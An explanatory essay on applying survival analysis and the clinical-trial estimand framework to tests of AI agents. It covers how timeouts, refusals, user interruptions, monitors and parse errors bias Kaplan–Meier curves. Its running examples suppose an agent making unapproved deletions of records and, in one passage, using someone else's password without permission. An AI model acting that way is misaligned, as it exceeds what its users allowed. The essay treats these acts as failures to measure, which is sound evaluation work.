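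An agent may also stop because it needs something from a person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for these stops. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while 12% were to request missing passwords or other access and 11% were to request approval.

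When an agent stops to ask a question, a real user answers and the agent carries on. In an unattended test, the run can end there. Async-RBench, for example, ends a run as soon as the main agent replies without calling a tool. The database agent has to ask before it deletes anything, so a test that ended the run at the first question would cut off the agents that follow this instruction and keep observing those that don't. The tester can avoid this by having a person or a program answer the questions.

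A refusal usually depends more on the request than on how the run has gone so far. It also doesn't have to end the run. Topol's test, for example, repeated each harmful request up to ten times. But some models can close the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), those two models can do so in consumer chats, in rare and extreme cases of persistent abuse. The user can still open a new chat or edit an earlier message. If a model closed the conversation during an adversarial test, the run would end because the pressure had been high, and the tester would have to decide whether a new chat counts as the same run.

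Finally, an agent can accidentally end its run by producing output that the software can't execute. Chen and colleagues stop an episode after too many invalid actions, and unparseable output also ends runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A confused agent is more likely to produce such output, but a model may also be bad at the required format from the first step, even if it understands the task.

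### When a person or a monitor steps in

In Anthropic's data, new Claude Code users, with about ten sessions behind them, interrupt 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupt about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does from one user message until it next stops. A typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, 19% of new users' four-turn sessions and 31% of experienced users' would contain at least one.

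New users more often approve each action before Claude takes it, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users let it run and step in when they see a problem. Their higher rate of interruptions therefore doesn't mean that Claude works worse for them. An agent could behave identically with both groups and still have a different rate of early endings with each.

Many interruptions reflect the state of the run. In 32% of all interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Others have little to do with how the run is going. In 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. A tester who records only "user interrupted" can't separate the two groups. The session usually continues after a correction, but any later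 success is partly due to the user.

Users also differ in when they give up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, some of which ran into trouble such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 19% of the troubled sessions failed with no code written, which Anthropic calls abandonment, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work, among other things, but novices may still have run into worse trouble. Both the trouble and the user's inexperience seem to contribute to abandonment, so a tester would need to record both.

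Stopping a run early is most closely linked to failure when someone stops the agent because it is about to fail. If a person watching the database agent sees it prepare an unapproved deletion at step 13 and stops it, the log shows thirteen steps without a failure. Without the interruption, the agent would almost certainly have failed at step 14. An automatic monitor that stops runs when it predicts a failure has the same effect, to the extent that its predictions are right.

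### A classification of early endings

In the table below, failure means a forbidden act during the run, such as an unapproved deletion. Under other definitions, some of these endings would be failures. For example, if failure means a wrong final answer, an agent that ends its run by submitting a wrong answer has failed.

| Ending | Usual cause | Could the agent still have failed? | Likely link to the run's condition |
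|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on time, tokens or money | The run is slow, wordy or expensive | Yes, with a larger budget | Moderate to strong, but weak if a tool or provider is slow |
| Infrastructure fault | Outage, failed login, sandbox crash | Yes, had the system kept working | Usually weak, unless the agent caused the fault |
| Agent submits its work | It has finished, or wrongly believes so | No, once it has shut down | Strong |
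| Agent asks a question or says it is blocked | Unclear instructions, missing access, need for approval | Yes, if someone answers | Moderate, and stronger on complex tasks |
| Agent refuses | The content of the request | Only if the user tries again | Weak if it refuses at the start, stronger later |
| Agent closes the conversation | Persistent abuse | Not in that conversation | Strong |
| Output that the software can't execute | Confusion, or a poor grasp of the format | Yes, if the software lets it try again | Moderate to strong |
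| Person interrupts | A correction, impatience or a change of plan | Yes, if the agent carries on | Mixed, and dependent on the person |
| Monitor stops the run | A forbidden act seems close | Yes, had the monitor not acted | Very strong |

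## When does an early ending distort the survival curve?

When a run ends early, the Kaplan–Meier estimator redistributes that run's weight among the runs still going, as it did with run C in the database example. The survival curve comes out too high if the run that ended was more likely to fail than the others, and too low if it was less likely to fail.

### An agent whose struggling runs end early

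An invented agent, A, shows how large the error can get. It makes 2,000 runs with a horizon of 30 steps, divided into three periods of ten. Half of the runs are steady. In each period, 10% of the remaining steady runs fail, and none ends early. The other half are struggling, and 50% of the remaining ones fail in each period. After each of the first two periods, 80% of the remaining struggling runs, chosen at random, end early. The log of every struggling run records a warning sign from the start, such as an error message at step 1.

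| Period | Runs at risk (steady + struggling) | Failures | Early endings afterwards | Kaplan–Meier | True curve without early endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (steps 1–10) | 1,000 + 1,000 | 100 + 500 = 600 | 400 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 (steps 11–20) | 900 + 100 | 90 + 50 = 140 | 40 | 0.602 | 0.530 |
| 3 (steps 21–30) | 810 + 10 | 81 + 5 = 86 | none | 0.539 | 0.427 |

The remaining 734 runs reach step 30 without failing.

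The Kaplan–Meier column is calculated from the totals alone, without the warning sign. The estimated hazards are 600/2,000, 140/1,000 and 86/820, so the curve drops to 0.70, then to 0.70 × 0.86 = 0.602, then to 0.602 × 0.895 = 0.539. Without early endings, all 500 struggling runs that survived period 1 would have entered period 2. Of these, 250 would have survived period 2 and 125 would have reached step 30, along with 729 steady runs, so survival to step 30 would have been 854/2,000 = 0.427.

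The gap comes from the 400 runs that end after period 1. All of them were struggling, and 200 would have failed in period 2. The estimator in effect assumes only 56 failures among them, because it applies the 14% failure rate of the 1,000 runs still going, nine in ten of which are steady. The missing 144 failures are 7.2% of the 2,000 runs, exactly the gap between 0.602 and 0.530. By period 3, only 10 of the 820 runs at risk are struggling, so the estimated hazard of 10.5% is close to that of a steady run.

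The size of the error depends on how many runs end early. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Chen, Bang and Hoch, 2024) quotes the statistician Lagakos, who expected very little bias when there is little censoring and possibly a lot when informative censoring is extensive. For Agent A, if only 10% of the surviving struggling runs ended early each time, instead of 80%, Kaplan–Meier would give 0.440 at step 30, close to the true 0.427. In tests of real agents, far more runs can end early, as the many timeouts on Terminal-Bench show.

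### Non-informative censoring in symbols

Let C be the last step at which the tester would observe a run if it didn't fail. The log shows only the smaller of C and the failure time T, and which of the two it was. In its simplest form, non-informative censoring means that T and C are independent:

P(T > t | C = c) = P(T > t) for all t and c

Agent A breaks this rule. Only struggling runs can have C = 10, and a struggling run has a 25% chance of getting past step 20, compared with 53% for all runs.

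A weaker form requires independence only among runs that are alike in some respect X, such as the task, the model or the warning sign:

P(T > t | C = c, X = x) = P(T > t | X = x)

Agent A meets this condition when X is the warning sign, because early endings are random among the struggling runs. A Kaplan–Meier curve fitted only to the struggling runs gives the correct values, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125. A tester who has logged the warning sign can therefore correct the overall curve, for instance by giving extra weight to the struggling runs that continued.

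Statisticians name these assumptions differently. In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) call the first random censoring and the second independent censoring, but others use "independent" for both. *Position* also reviews 92 recent survival analysis papers and finds that about 72% used performance measures that didn't match their aims, often without stating any assumption about censoring.

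Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, compared eight versions of the assumption and showed that they come down to two. The weaker of these is exactly what the Kaplan–Meier estimator needs in order to be right in a large sample:

P(T = t | T ≥ t, C ≥ t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The hazard on the left is for runs still under observation, and the hazard on the right is for all runs that would have reached that point without early endings. For agent A in period 2, these are 14% and 24%.

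The stronger version is that runs ending early at any point have the same prospects as all runs that would have got past that point. A curve can be right even if this is false, provided the errors cancel. For example, runs that ended at step 10 might have failed more often than the rest at some later step, and runs that ended at step 20 less often at that step. But Overgaard and Hansen show that forecasts for cases still under observation require the stronger version. A warning system like the one in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, which estimates the chance that an ongoing conversation will fail within two turns, would require it if some conversations broke off early.

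### Why the log can't confirm the assumption

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered an animal that can die of several causes. For each cause, one can imagine the age at which the animal would die if no other cause existed. Researchers can observe only the earliest of these ages, just as an early ending hides the step at which a run would have failed. Tsiatis proved that whatever ages and causes of death researchers observe, some model in which the imagined ages are independent reproduces them perfectly. A good fit between such a model and the data is therefore no evidence of independence, although researchers often took it as reassurance.

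Suppose Agent A's log doesn't record the warning sign. The tester then sees 600 failures and 400 early endings, then 140 failures and 40 early endings, then 86 failures and 734 runs that reach step 30. These six numbers fit two cases equally well, and no calculation with them can tell the two apart. In the first, some runs are steady and others are struggling, and the true value at step 30 is 0.427. In the second, all 2,000 runs are alike, with hazards of 30%, 14% and 10.5%, and they end early at random, so the true value is 0.539.

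The error can also go the other way. In Tsiatis's own example, animals that would withstand one cause of death for a long time tend to succumb early to the other. The true chance of surviving the first cause alone to age t is e^(−0.1t), but a calculation that assumes independence gives

e^(−(0.1t + 0.01t²))

when the parameter linking the two causes is 0.02. At age 10, the true chance is 0.37 and the calculated one is 0.14.

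Recording more about each run makes the assumption more plausible but no easier to test. *Proximal Survival Analysis to Handle Dependent Right Censoring* (2022) points out that independence given covariates is also compatible with any data one could observe. If struggling runs are more likely both to fail and to end early, the tester has good reason to doubt the simple assumption. But the tester can't tell from the log whether chance alone decides which struggling runs end early, or whether those in the worst trouble are more likely to.

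Overgaard and Hansen conclude that evidence for or against the assumption has to come from outside the data. Someone testing agents can get this evidence more easily than a doctor can, because a tester can sometimes resume a stopped run. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) did this in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. Their agent had a limit of seven steps, and 458 of its 2,000 runs hit it. They resumed 100 of these runs, each up to ten times from the point where it had stopped. Among the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, an average of 24% of continuations succeeded, and 68% of the runs had no successful continuation. By comparison, 58% of the runs that had finished within the limit succeeded.

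So the stopped runs clearly had worse prospects than the finished ones. For a survival curve, though, the tester would need to compare stopped runs with others that were still going at the same step. Resuming a run is still better evidence than starting again, as Wu and colleagues did with their timed-out coding runs, because it preserves whatever had gone wrong before the run stopped. A tester who can't resume runs can calculate bounds on the answer. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (Wang, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) does this for patients who drop out of clinical studies.

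### A fixed horizon on the failure's own clock

A common horizon does not distort the survival curve up to that horizon if it is measured on the same clock as the failure, as it was in the three studies that used one. If every run stops at step 30, the censoring time C is always 30, so it is independent of the failure time even if half of the runs are close to failing by then.

The data contain no information about survival beyond step 30, and Overgaard and Hansen's condition covers only the range in which some runs are still under observation. Lin (2000), in *Linear regression analysis of censored medical costs*, makes the same point about patients, noting that if none were followed for ten years, researchers can't estimate ten-year costs without strict assumptions about how costs develop. Two agents might have identical curves up to step 30 that diverge at step 35, when one agent runs out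 of room for earlier text and loses the instruction not to delete records. To extend a curve past the horizon, a tester has to assume its shape, as Ord did when he assumed a constant hazard, an assumption he later withdrew.

Ending observation on a set date is more likely to distort the curve than ending each run after a fixed number of steps. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020) gives the example of a medical study that stops on a certain day after years in which treatment improved. Patients who joined late have a better outlook and a shorter time under observation, so the censoring is informative. It becomes non-informative if the researchers compare only patients diagnosed in the same period. The same problem could arise if a developer improves an agent every week and stops collecting logs on the last day of the month. The newest and best runs would have the shortest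 logs, and the curve would be too low unless the developer analysed each version separately.

### When the limit and the failure use different clocks

When a tester counts failures in steps, a limit in minutes stops slow runs at earlier steps than fast ones. With a 60-minute limit, C is 60 for a run that takes one minute per step and 10 for a run that takes six minutes per step.

A time limit distorts the curve if slow runs fail at a different rate from fast ones. Suppose half of the runs are fast, with a hazard of 1% per step, and the other half are slow because they go round in loops, with a hazard of 5% per step. The curve is correct up to step 10, where it is at 0.75. The limit then ends all the remaining slow runs, and the curve falls by 1% per step because only fast runs are left. At step 30, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 0.61, but it would be 0.48 without the limit.

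Slow runs can also take six minutes per step because they check their work. If their hazard is 1% per step and that of the fast runs is 5%, the true survival at step 30 is still 0.48, but Kaplan–Meier now gives 0.27. If fast and slow runs have the same hazard per step, the limit leaves fewer runs to learn from after step 10 but doesn't bias the curve. A tester therefore needs to know how pace relates to failure before guessing the direction of the error.

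Health economists ran into this problem when they used the Kaplan–Meier estimator for medical costs, with dollars spent in place of time survived. In *On the use of survival analysis techniques to estimate medical care costs* (1999), Etzioni, Feuer and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients who lived for up to 60 months. Half cost $1 a month and half cost $10. Observation ended at a random month unrelated to a patient's health or costs. The Kaplan–Meier curve was very accurate when measured in months but much too high when measured in dollars.

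This happens because a patient who costs $1 a month can never cost more than $60. If observation ends when that patient has cost $30, the estimator shifts the patient's weight to those still under observation at $30. Many of them cost $10 a month and may go on to cost several hundred dollars. When the researchers changed the two rates to $1 and $2 a month, the error almost disappeared.

Lin explains that because patients accumulate costs at different rates, the cost at the end of observation is correlated with the final cost, even if observation ends at random. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with quality-adjusted life-years, a measure in which a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health. A healthy patient accumulates them faster, so has more of them both when observation ends and at death. *Incremental net benefit in randomized clinical trials with quality-adjusted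 survival* (2003) calls this "induced dependent censoring", because switching from ordinary years to quality-adjusted years creates the dependence.

In the medical case, the dependence arises because when patients die depends on elapsed time, not on how much money has been spent. Some agent failures also depend on elapsed time. Suppose an agent's login expires after 40 minutes, and the agent then uses someone else's password without permission. A run at one minute per step fails at about step 40, and a run at six minutes per step fails at about step 7. If other causes of failure work in the same way, slow runs will both fail and reach the time limit at earlier steps than fast runs, even if they are otherwise no worse.

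A tester also can't count on the errors cancelling when comparing two agents. In another simulation, Etzioni and colleagues compared two groups of patients. Patients in the second group died twice as fast on average but cost twice as much per month, so the total cost up to death had the same distribution in both groups. Cox regression, the standard method for comparing hazards, should have given a hazard ratio of 1.0, but the average over 100 simulations was 1.2.

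The simplest remedy is to measure time to failure in the same unit as the limit. If the tester measures it in minutes, a 60-minute limit is an ordinary fixed horizon. But this changes what the curve measures. If two agents make mistakes at the same rate per step and one works twice as fast, the faster agent will have the worse curve in minutes. The remedy also works for only one limit at a time, and testers usually set several.

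Etzioni and colleagues recommend another way to estimate average costs. They estimate survival in months, where the censoring is non-informative. They then multiply the share of patients alive in each month by the survivors' average cost that month, and add up the results. For an agent, the tester would multiply the share of runs that survive to each minute by the average number of steps those runs take in that minute. The sum is the average number of steps a run completes before it fails or reaches the time limit, but the method doesn't give a whole survival curve in steps.

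### Step limits and parse errors on WebShop

Raghu and colleagues sorted early endings by whether they were informative. They ran Google's open model Gemma 4 31B on four benchmarks, including the simulated shop WebShop, where they had fixed a limit of 30 steps in advance. Of 500 WebShop runs, 163 finished, 145 hit the step limit and 192 ended in parse errors, where the software couldn't interpret the agent's output. The researchers treated the runs that hit the limit as non-informatively censored. They excluded the runs with parse errors as informative, because an agent that produces malformed output is probably also struggling with the task.

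The researchers are interested in eventual success rather than the first failure. At each step, the agent states how confident it is that it will complete the task, and the researchers score these statements as forecasts. The step limit is a bigger problem here than for a survival curve, because a run that stops at step 30 with the task unfinished has no final result to compare with the forecasts.

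Raghu and colleagues therefore make two assumptions. The first is that, for a given task, the stopping point is independent of the step at which the run's outcome would have become clear. A limit fixed in advance meets this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail does not. The second is that, once we know everything in the log up to the stop, knowing that the run was stopped doesn't help us predict whether it would have succeeded. This can hold even if the log is full of bad signs.

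Runs that hit the 30-step limit lasted 30.0 steps on average, and finished runs lasted 9.88. The researchers see this as consistent with harder tasks using all the allowed steps. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because a run that hits the limit lasts 30 steps by definition and a finished run has to end by then. The agent's stated confidence hardly differed between the two groups.

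The score is based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecasts gave to the actual outcome, so a score closer to zero is better. After the researchers recalibrated the stated confidence, the score was −0.816 for the finished runs alone and −0.657 with the 145 stopped runs included. The difference is 0.159 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), with a 95% interval from 0.133 to 0.188.

The researchers didn't know how the stopped runs would have turned out, so they scored all of them as failures, which they acknowledge is an approximation. The recalibrated forecasts were mostly pessimistic, so this improved their score. On HotpotQA, where the researchers could use the results of resumed runs instead, the score on the stopped runs fell by 0.105 nats. A correction of that size on WebShop would reduce the shift by about 0.05 nats, since stopped runs are 47% of the sample.

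The published score excludes the 192 runs that ended in parse errors, which are 38% of all runs. Nobody who starts a run on WebShop knows whether it will end in a parse error, so a result for the other 308 runs doesn't describe what a user would get. We also don't know how many of the 192 would have succeeded if the software had asked the agent to try again. As a check, the researchers added them as ordinary censored runs, and the score rose by about 0.04 nats. But this again scores all of them as failures, so it doesn't show how many would have succeeded after a retry.

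Parse errors may have less to do with trouble in the run than the researchers assume, because they were rare on the other benchmarks. The same model had 2 parse errors in 2,290 runs on StrategyQA, 13 in 2,000 on HotpotQA and none in 278 on Tau2-Bench. Something about WebShop, perhaps the format in which the agent has to give its commands, must account for much of the difference. If the errors are equally likely in good and bad runs, they are non-informative. A tester could find out by resuming the 192 runs with software that lets the agent correct the error.

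For a curve of time to first failure, the importance of the two groups would be reversed. The 192 runs that broke off at various earlier steps could distort the curve, but the 145 that reached the limit would not.

### Does a stopped run have a failure time?

A patient who moves abroad during a medical study will still die at some point, even if the researchers never learn when. But a run that the software shuts down doesn't continue, so the step at which it would have failed without the shutdown is hypothetical.

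Wen, Sarvet and Young (2025), in *On treating right-censoring events like treatments*, distinguish two quantities that researchers often confuse: the chance of surviving to a given time if no event had ended observation early, and the chance of surviving to that time with such events left to happen as they do. The two are equal if the events don't affect survival. A participant moving abroad might be such an event, and so would a crash of the logging program while the agent keeps working in its sandbox.

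A time limit prevents every failure that would have come later, so the quantity defined with the limit differs from the one defined without it, as happened for run C. At least given what the log records, only the quantity without the limit requires the tester to assume non-informative censoring.

Cancer researchers have often skipped this choice. *Time-to-event estimands and loss to follow-up in oncology* (Siegel, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that in past analyses they simply censored patients at the end of their assessments, often without asking whether the censoring was informative. The paper uses the term "implied estimand" for the best interpretation one can give such a result afterwards. Agent A's 0.539 is hard to interpret even in this way. If no runs had ended early, 0.427 of them would have reached step 30 without failing. With early endings, 0.587 of the runs never failed,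 so 0.539 matches neither fraction.

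## What does the estimand framework from clinical trials add?

Agent A's 0.539 came from censoring runs without first deciding what to estimate. Cancer researchers did the same for years, partly because regulators told them to. Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. Some patients start another therapy before either happens. According to Siegel and colleagues, the FDA's 2007 guidance required researchers to censor these patients, and its 2018 guidance made this optional. In 2013, the European Medicines Agency instead recommended that researchers keep following these patients and record when the tumour grows, whatever the patient is taking by then.

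The result under the European rule describes patients who start on a drug and may later switch to another. The result under the American rule describes what would happen if nobody switched, but only if the patients who switched would otherwise have fared like those who didn't. Siegel and colleagues consider that assumption generally unreasonable, because doctors usually change a therapy when it doesn't seem to be working. The assumption can also cover many patients. In the CheckMate-037 trial, 37% of the comparison group immediately left for other immunotherapies.

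Training slides from ICH (2021), a council in which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, illustrate the problem with a dispute over the diabetes drug dapagliflozin. The company measured the change in patients' blood sugar over 24 weeks. Patients whose blood sugar stayed too high were given an extra drug, called rescue medication. The company discarded every measurement taken after rescue and used the patient's last earlier value instead, while the FDA's reviewer kept the later measurements. The company's analysis fits the question of how well the drug works when no rescue medication is available, and the reviewer's fits the question of how well it works whether or not patients need rescue. The company had never stated which question it wanted to answer. Rescue medication also lowers blood sugar, so if more patients on placebo need it, the difference between the groups shrinks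 and an effective drug can look weak.

Regulators set out the estimand framework in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). Researchers who follow it first define the estimand, then design the trial to suit it, and then choose an estimator.

Censoring is part of the estimator, as Rufibach (2017), in *Treatment Effect Quantification for Time-to-event Endpoints*, argued about a draft of the addendum, and the same censoring can serve two estimands. Agent A is an example. Its hazards of 30%, 14% and 10.5% gave the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 0.539 for survival without early endings. But one can also multiply each hazard by the share of all 2,000 runs still at risk in that period, and add the results:

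0.30 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.105 × 0.41 = 0.413

This is the share of runs that fail when early endings happen as they normally do. It is exactly 826 of 2,000, and calculating it requires no assumption about the runs that ended early.

### The five attributes

ICH's training slides list five attributes of an estimand. The table applies them to the diabetes trial, using the FDA reviewer's question, and to a test of the database agent.

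| Attribute | Diabetes trial | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with type 2 diabetes who meet the entry criteria | The clean-up jobs the agent will get, in realistic proportions |
| Treatment | Dapagliflozin or placebo | A model with its tools, instructions and budget |
| Variable | Change in blood sugar over 24 weeks | The step of the first unapproved deletion |
| Intercurrent events | Use of rescue medication, with later measurements still counted | Quitting, timing out or stopping to ask, with a rule for each |
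| Population-level summary | Difference between the groups' average changes | Share of runs free of failure after step 10, median, or restricted mean |

The official text labels only four of these as attributes, and researchers specify any remaining intercurrent events alongside them. Statisticians therefore disagree about whether there are four attributes or five, but the framework's content is the same either way.

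For an agent, the population is a distribution of tasks. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, for example, each model's curve had a different population of questions. The population also affects how often intercurrent events happen, and Rufibach notes that this changes the value of the estimand. If a tester adds longer jobs, more runs will time out, even though the agent has not changed.

The definition of the treatment has to include the budget. ICH gives the example of a drug that patients take on top of a background therapy "dosed as required", where a change in the background dose is part of the treatment and not an intercurrent event. Wu and colleagues likewise made their 20-minute limit part of what they tested. In a time-to-failure test, the tester still needs a rule for how to count a timeout, because a run that has stopped can't fail later.

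Some summaries of the difference between two agents depend on when runs are stopped. Suppose one agent's hazard is twice the other's for the first ten steps and the same afterwards. If most runs are stopped at step 10, Cox regression will give a hazard ratio close to 2. If no run is stopped before step 30, the ratio will be lower, although neither agent has changed. Rufibach therefore questions whether the hazard ratio should remain the standard summary. Survival at a stated step and a restricted mean with a stated horizon both avoid this problem.

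Researchers often leave these details out. In a review that Rufibach cites, about half of the articles from major clinical journals did not clearly define their time-to-event endpoint.

### Intercurrent event or missing data?

ICH defines an intercurrent event as one that happens after treatment starts and affects "either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements". Rescue medication affects what a blood sugar reading means, and death prevents any further reading. Missing data are those that would be meaningful for the chosen estimand but were not collected. Researchers deal with intercurrent events when they define the question, and with missing data when they analyse the results.

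Suppose the database agent works through all 20 steps, but a disk fault destroys the log entries after step 9. If the agent made an unapproved deletion at step 14, the failure happened but the tester doesn't know about it. The lost entries are missing data. The tester can keep the same question, but has to judge whether runs with lost logs resemble the others.

If the agent instead quits after step 9, step 14 never happens, so better logging couldn't record it. Users will see the agent quit too. ICH stresses that researchers shouldn't treat such events as flaws in a trial, because they also happen in ordinary practice. Quitting is therefore an intercurrent event, and the tester has to decide how the question should account for it.

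A server crash is harder to classify. If the tester wants to know how reliable the whole service is, outages included, the crash is an intercurrent event. If it happened on the tester's equipment and users would never encounter it, it is more like a patient leaving a study, which ICH treats as missing data. If the agent caused the crash by filling the memory, the crash is part of the agent's behaviour, so it is again an intercurrent event. The log might contain the same error message in all three cases. ICH advises researchers to record why data are missing, since a patient listed as "lost to follow-up" may have stopped because the treatment wasn't working.

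Statisticians also dispute how ICH separates intercurrent events from missing data. Siegel, Weber and Englert (2022), in *The Role of Occlusion*, point out that a patient leaving a study fits ICH's definition of an intercurrent event because it prevents further measurements, yet ICH classes it as missing data. In their earlier paper, Siegel and colleagues recommend assuming that a loss to follow-up is related to the treatment unless there is a clear scientific reason to think otherwise. A tester who followed this advice would attribute an unexplained crash to the agent until evidence showed another cause.

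Whether data are missing also depends on the estimand. A run that reaches step 30 has no missing data if the tester wants the share of runs that have not failed after step 30. But if the tester wants the median number of steps before failure, and most runs have not failed by step 30, the data on later steps are missing.

### Five strategies in one notation

ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events but gives no formulas for them. *Inference for cumulative incidences and treatment effects in randomized controlled trials* (Deng, Han and Zhou, 2025) supplies these formulas for event times, using potential outcomes. A potential outcome is what would happen to a patient under a given treatment, whether or not the patient actually gets it.

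For agents, let w be 1 for one agent and 0 for the other. T(w) is the step at which agent w would first fail on a task, and R(w) is the last step before an intercurrent event, such as quitting. Each is infinite (∞) if its event never happens. The table adapts the formulas to steps. Each formula gives the probability of failure by step t, and the two agents are compared by the difference between their probabilities.

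| Strategy | Question | Probability | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Does the agent fail by step t, whether or not the event happens first? | P(T(w) ≤ t) | Failure must remain possible after the event |
| Hypothetical | Would it fail by step t in a scenario without the event? | P(T′(w) ≤ t), where T′(w) is the failure step in that scenario | A precise scenario, and assumptions or an experiment to fill in the unseen steps |
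| Composite | Does it fail or have the event by step t? | P(min(T(w), R(w)) ≤ t) | The event must be bad enough to count as a failure |
| While-running (ICH's "while on treatment") | Does it fail by step t, before the event? | P(T(w) ≤ t and T(w) ≤ R(w)) | Care in comparing agents that have the event at different rates |
| Principal stratum | Does it fail by step t on tasks where neither agent would have the event? | P(T(w) ≤ t, given R(1) = R(0) = ∞) | A way to identify those tasks |

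For the six runs in the first example, the while-running, hypothetical and composite strategies give survival figures of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.17 respectively. Each figure is one minus the strategy's probability in the table. The treatment-policy strategy gives no value unless someone lets C continue, and the principal-stratum strategy requires a second agent. A tester can also use different strategies for different kinds of ending.

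ICH rules out the treatment-policy strategy for events such as death, because no later measurement exists. Deng and colleagues likewise restrict it to events after which the outcome is still possible. The strategy therefore works if a user interrupts the database agent, corrects it and lets it carry on, because the agent can still make an unapproved deletion, but not if the software shuts the run down at ten minutes. Siegel and colleagues add that the strategy fails if researchers routinely stop following patients after the event, even though the patients could still have the outcome. A tester who stops logging whenever a user interrupts would have this problem.

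When time is counted in steps, an agent might make an unapproved deletion and quit in the same step. The table counts this as a failure under the while-running strategy, following the usual Kaplan–Meier convention. But *tteICE* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), software that calculates all five estimands, places quitting, the intercurrent event, before the failure when the two coincide, so the failure would not count. Such ties are common when runs last only 20 steps, so the tester should settle the rule in advance.

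Results that rest on different strategies aren't comparable. *Estimands and Their Implications for Evidence Synthesis for Oncology*, a 2024 simulation study, describes this problem in research that pools cancer trials. Some trials ignore treatment switches and others censor patients when they switch, so an average of their results has no clear meaning. A leaderboard that averaged Terminal-Bench and PAST-Bench scores would have the same flaw, since the two benchmarks score timeouts differently.

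### The target-trial criticism

In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026), Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues prefer to define a causal question by writing the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer it, which they call the target trial. They object that E9(R1) has researchers consider intercurrent events before specifying what patients should do. Suppose one patient stops a drug because of serious side effects and another because he dislikes his doctor. If the protocol tells patients to stop when they have serious side effects, only the second patient has departed from it.

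They also object that "intercurrent event" combines two different things, non-adherence (a departure from the planned treatment) and competing events (which make the outcome impossible). The distinction is useful for agents. If the planned system has a ten-minute limit, a timeout follows the plan but rules out a later failure, so it is only a competing event. If the provider switches the run to a smaller model halfway through, the run departs from the plan but can still fail, so the switch is only non-adherence. A server crash can be both non-adherence and a competing event.

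They object most strongly to the "while on treatment" strategy, which they argue describes an estimator because it specifies which data to use and leaves the causal question open. If researchers censor patients who stop a drug, they are implicitly asking what would happen if everyone kept taking it regardless of side effects. The answer is right only if those who stopped would have fared like those who continued. Researchers who censor at death are implicitly asking what would happen if nobody could die, which is rarely of practical interest.

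Hernán and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to the while-running probability in Deng, Han and Zhou's formula, P(T(w) ≤ t and T(w) ≤ R(w)). This probability is an estimand because its definition doesn't involve censoring or data, and it has a definite value even if nobody runs the trial. Hernán and colleagues themselves accept a "total effect", in which a patient who has a competing event counts as never having the outcome. For competing events, this is the same as comparing while-running probabilities. Their objection does apply to censoring at the event and reading the result off a Kaplan–Meier curve. It is also stronger for repeated measurements such as blood sugar, because the last value before the event comes at a different time for each patient.

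Supporters of the addendum don't agree on the label either. Fang and Jin (2025) think "while on treatment" doesn't fit event times, and their paper, *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, adds a sixth strategy for competing risks. The formula for that strategy gives the same probability as the while-running row of the table. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement but consider "while on treatment" the best fit among ICH's five strategies.

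The complaint about the order of work has some merit, but ICH allows researchers to include stopping rules and additional drugs in the treatment, and Hernán and colleagues accept that both frameworks can lead to the same estimand. Testers can avoid the problem by writing down the agent's budget and its permitted reasons for stopping before they list intercurrent events.

### From patients to tasks

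When the framework is applied to AI agents, the task corresponds to the patient and the agent to the drug. The fit is imperfect because there is usually nothing left to observe once a run stops, so many early endings are more like a patient dying than a patient stopping the drug.

Siegel, Weber and Englert's paper distinguishes terminal events, which no study could look beyond, from occluding events, where a particular study stops looking, perhaps only because the researchers chose to. A timeout is occluding, since the tester could have let the run continue. An agent shutting down after removing every duplicate is closer to a terminal event.

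The framework also fits less easily because many agent tests only describe one agent's survival curve, with no second arm to show what difference the agent makes. ICH does apply its principles to single-arm trials, however, and Fang and Jin treat the survival probability under one course of treatment as an estimand. If every run is observed until it fails, ends early or reaches the horizon, composite and while-running results for one agent are simple shares of runs. A hypothetical result is a causal claim even without a second agent, because it concerns what a stopped run would have done under other conditions.

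In other ways, agents are easier to study than patients. A patient in an ordinary two-arm trial gets only one of the treatments, so researchers never observe both R(1) and R(0). Hernán and colleagues criticise principal strata partly because nobody can identify the patients who belong to them. But a tester can give the same task to both agents, several times if necessary. Some difficulty remains because an agent's behaviour varies between attempts. An agent that quits a task half of the time has a one in eight chance of not quitting in any of three attempts, so the tester could wrongly conclude that it never quits that task.

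Testers can also resume runs, as Raghu and colleagues did, but researchers can't keep patients in a trial against their will. Some cancer patients have to leave one trial before they can enter another.

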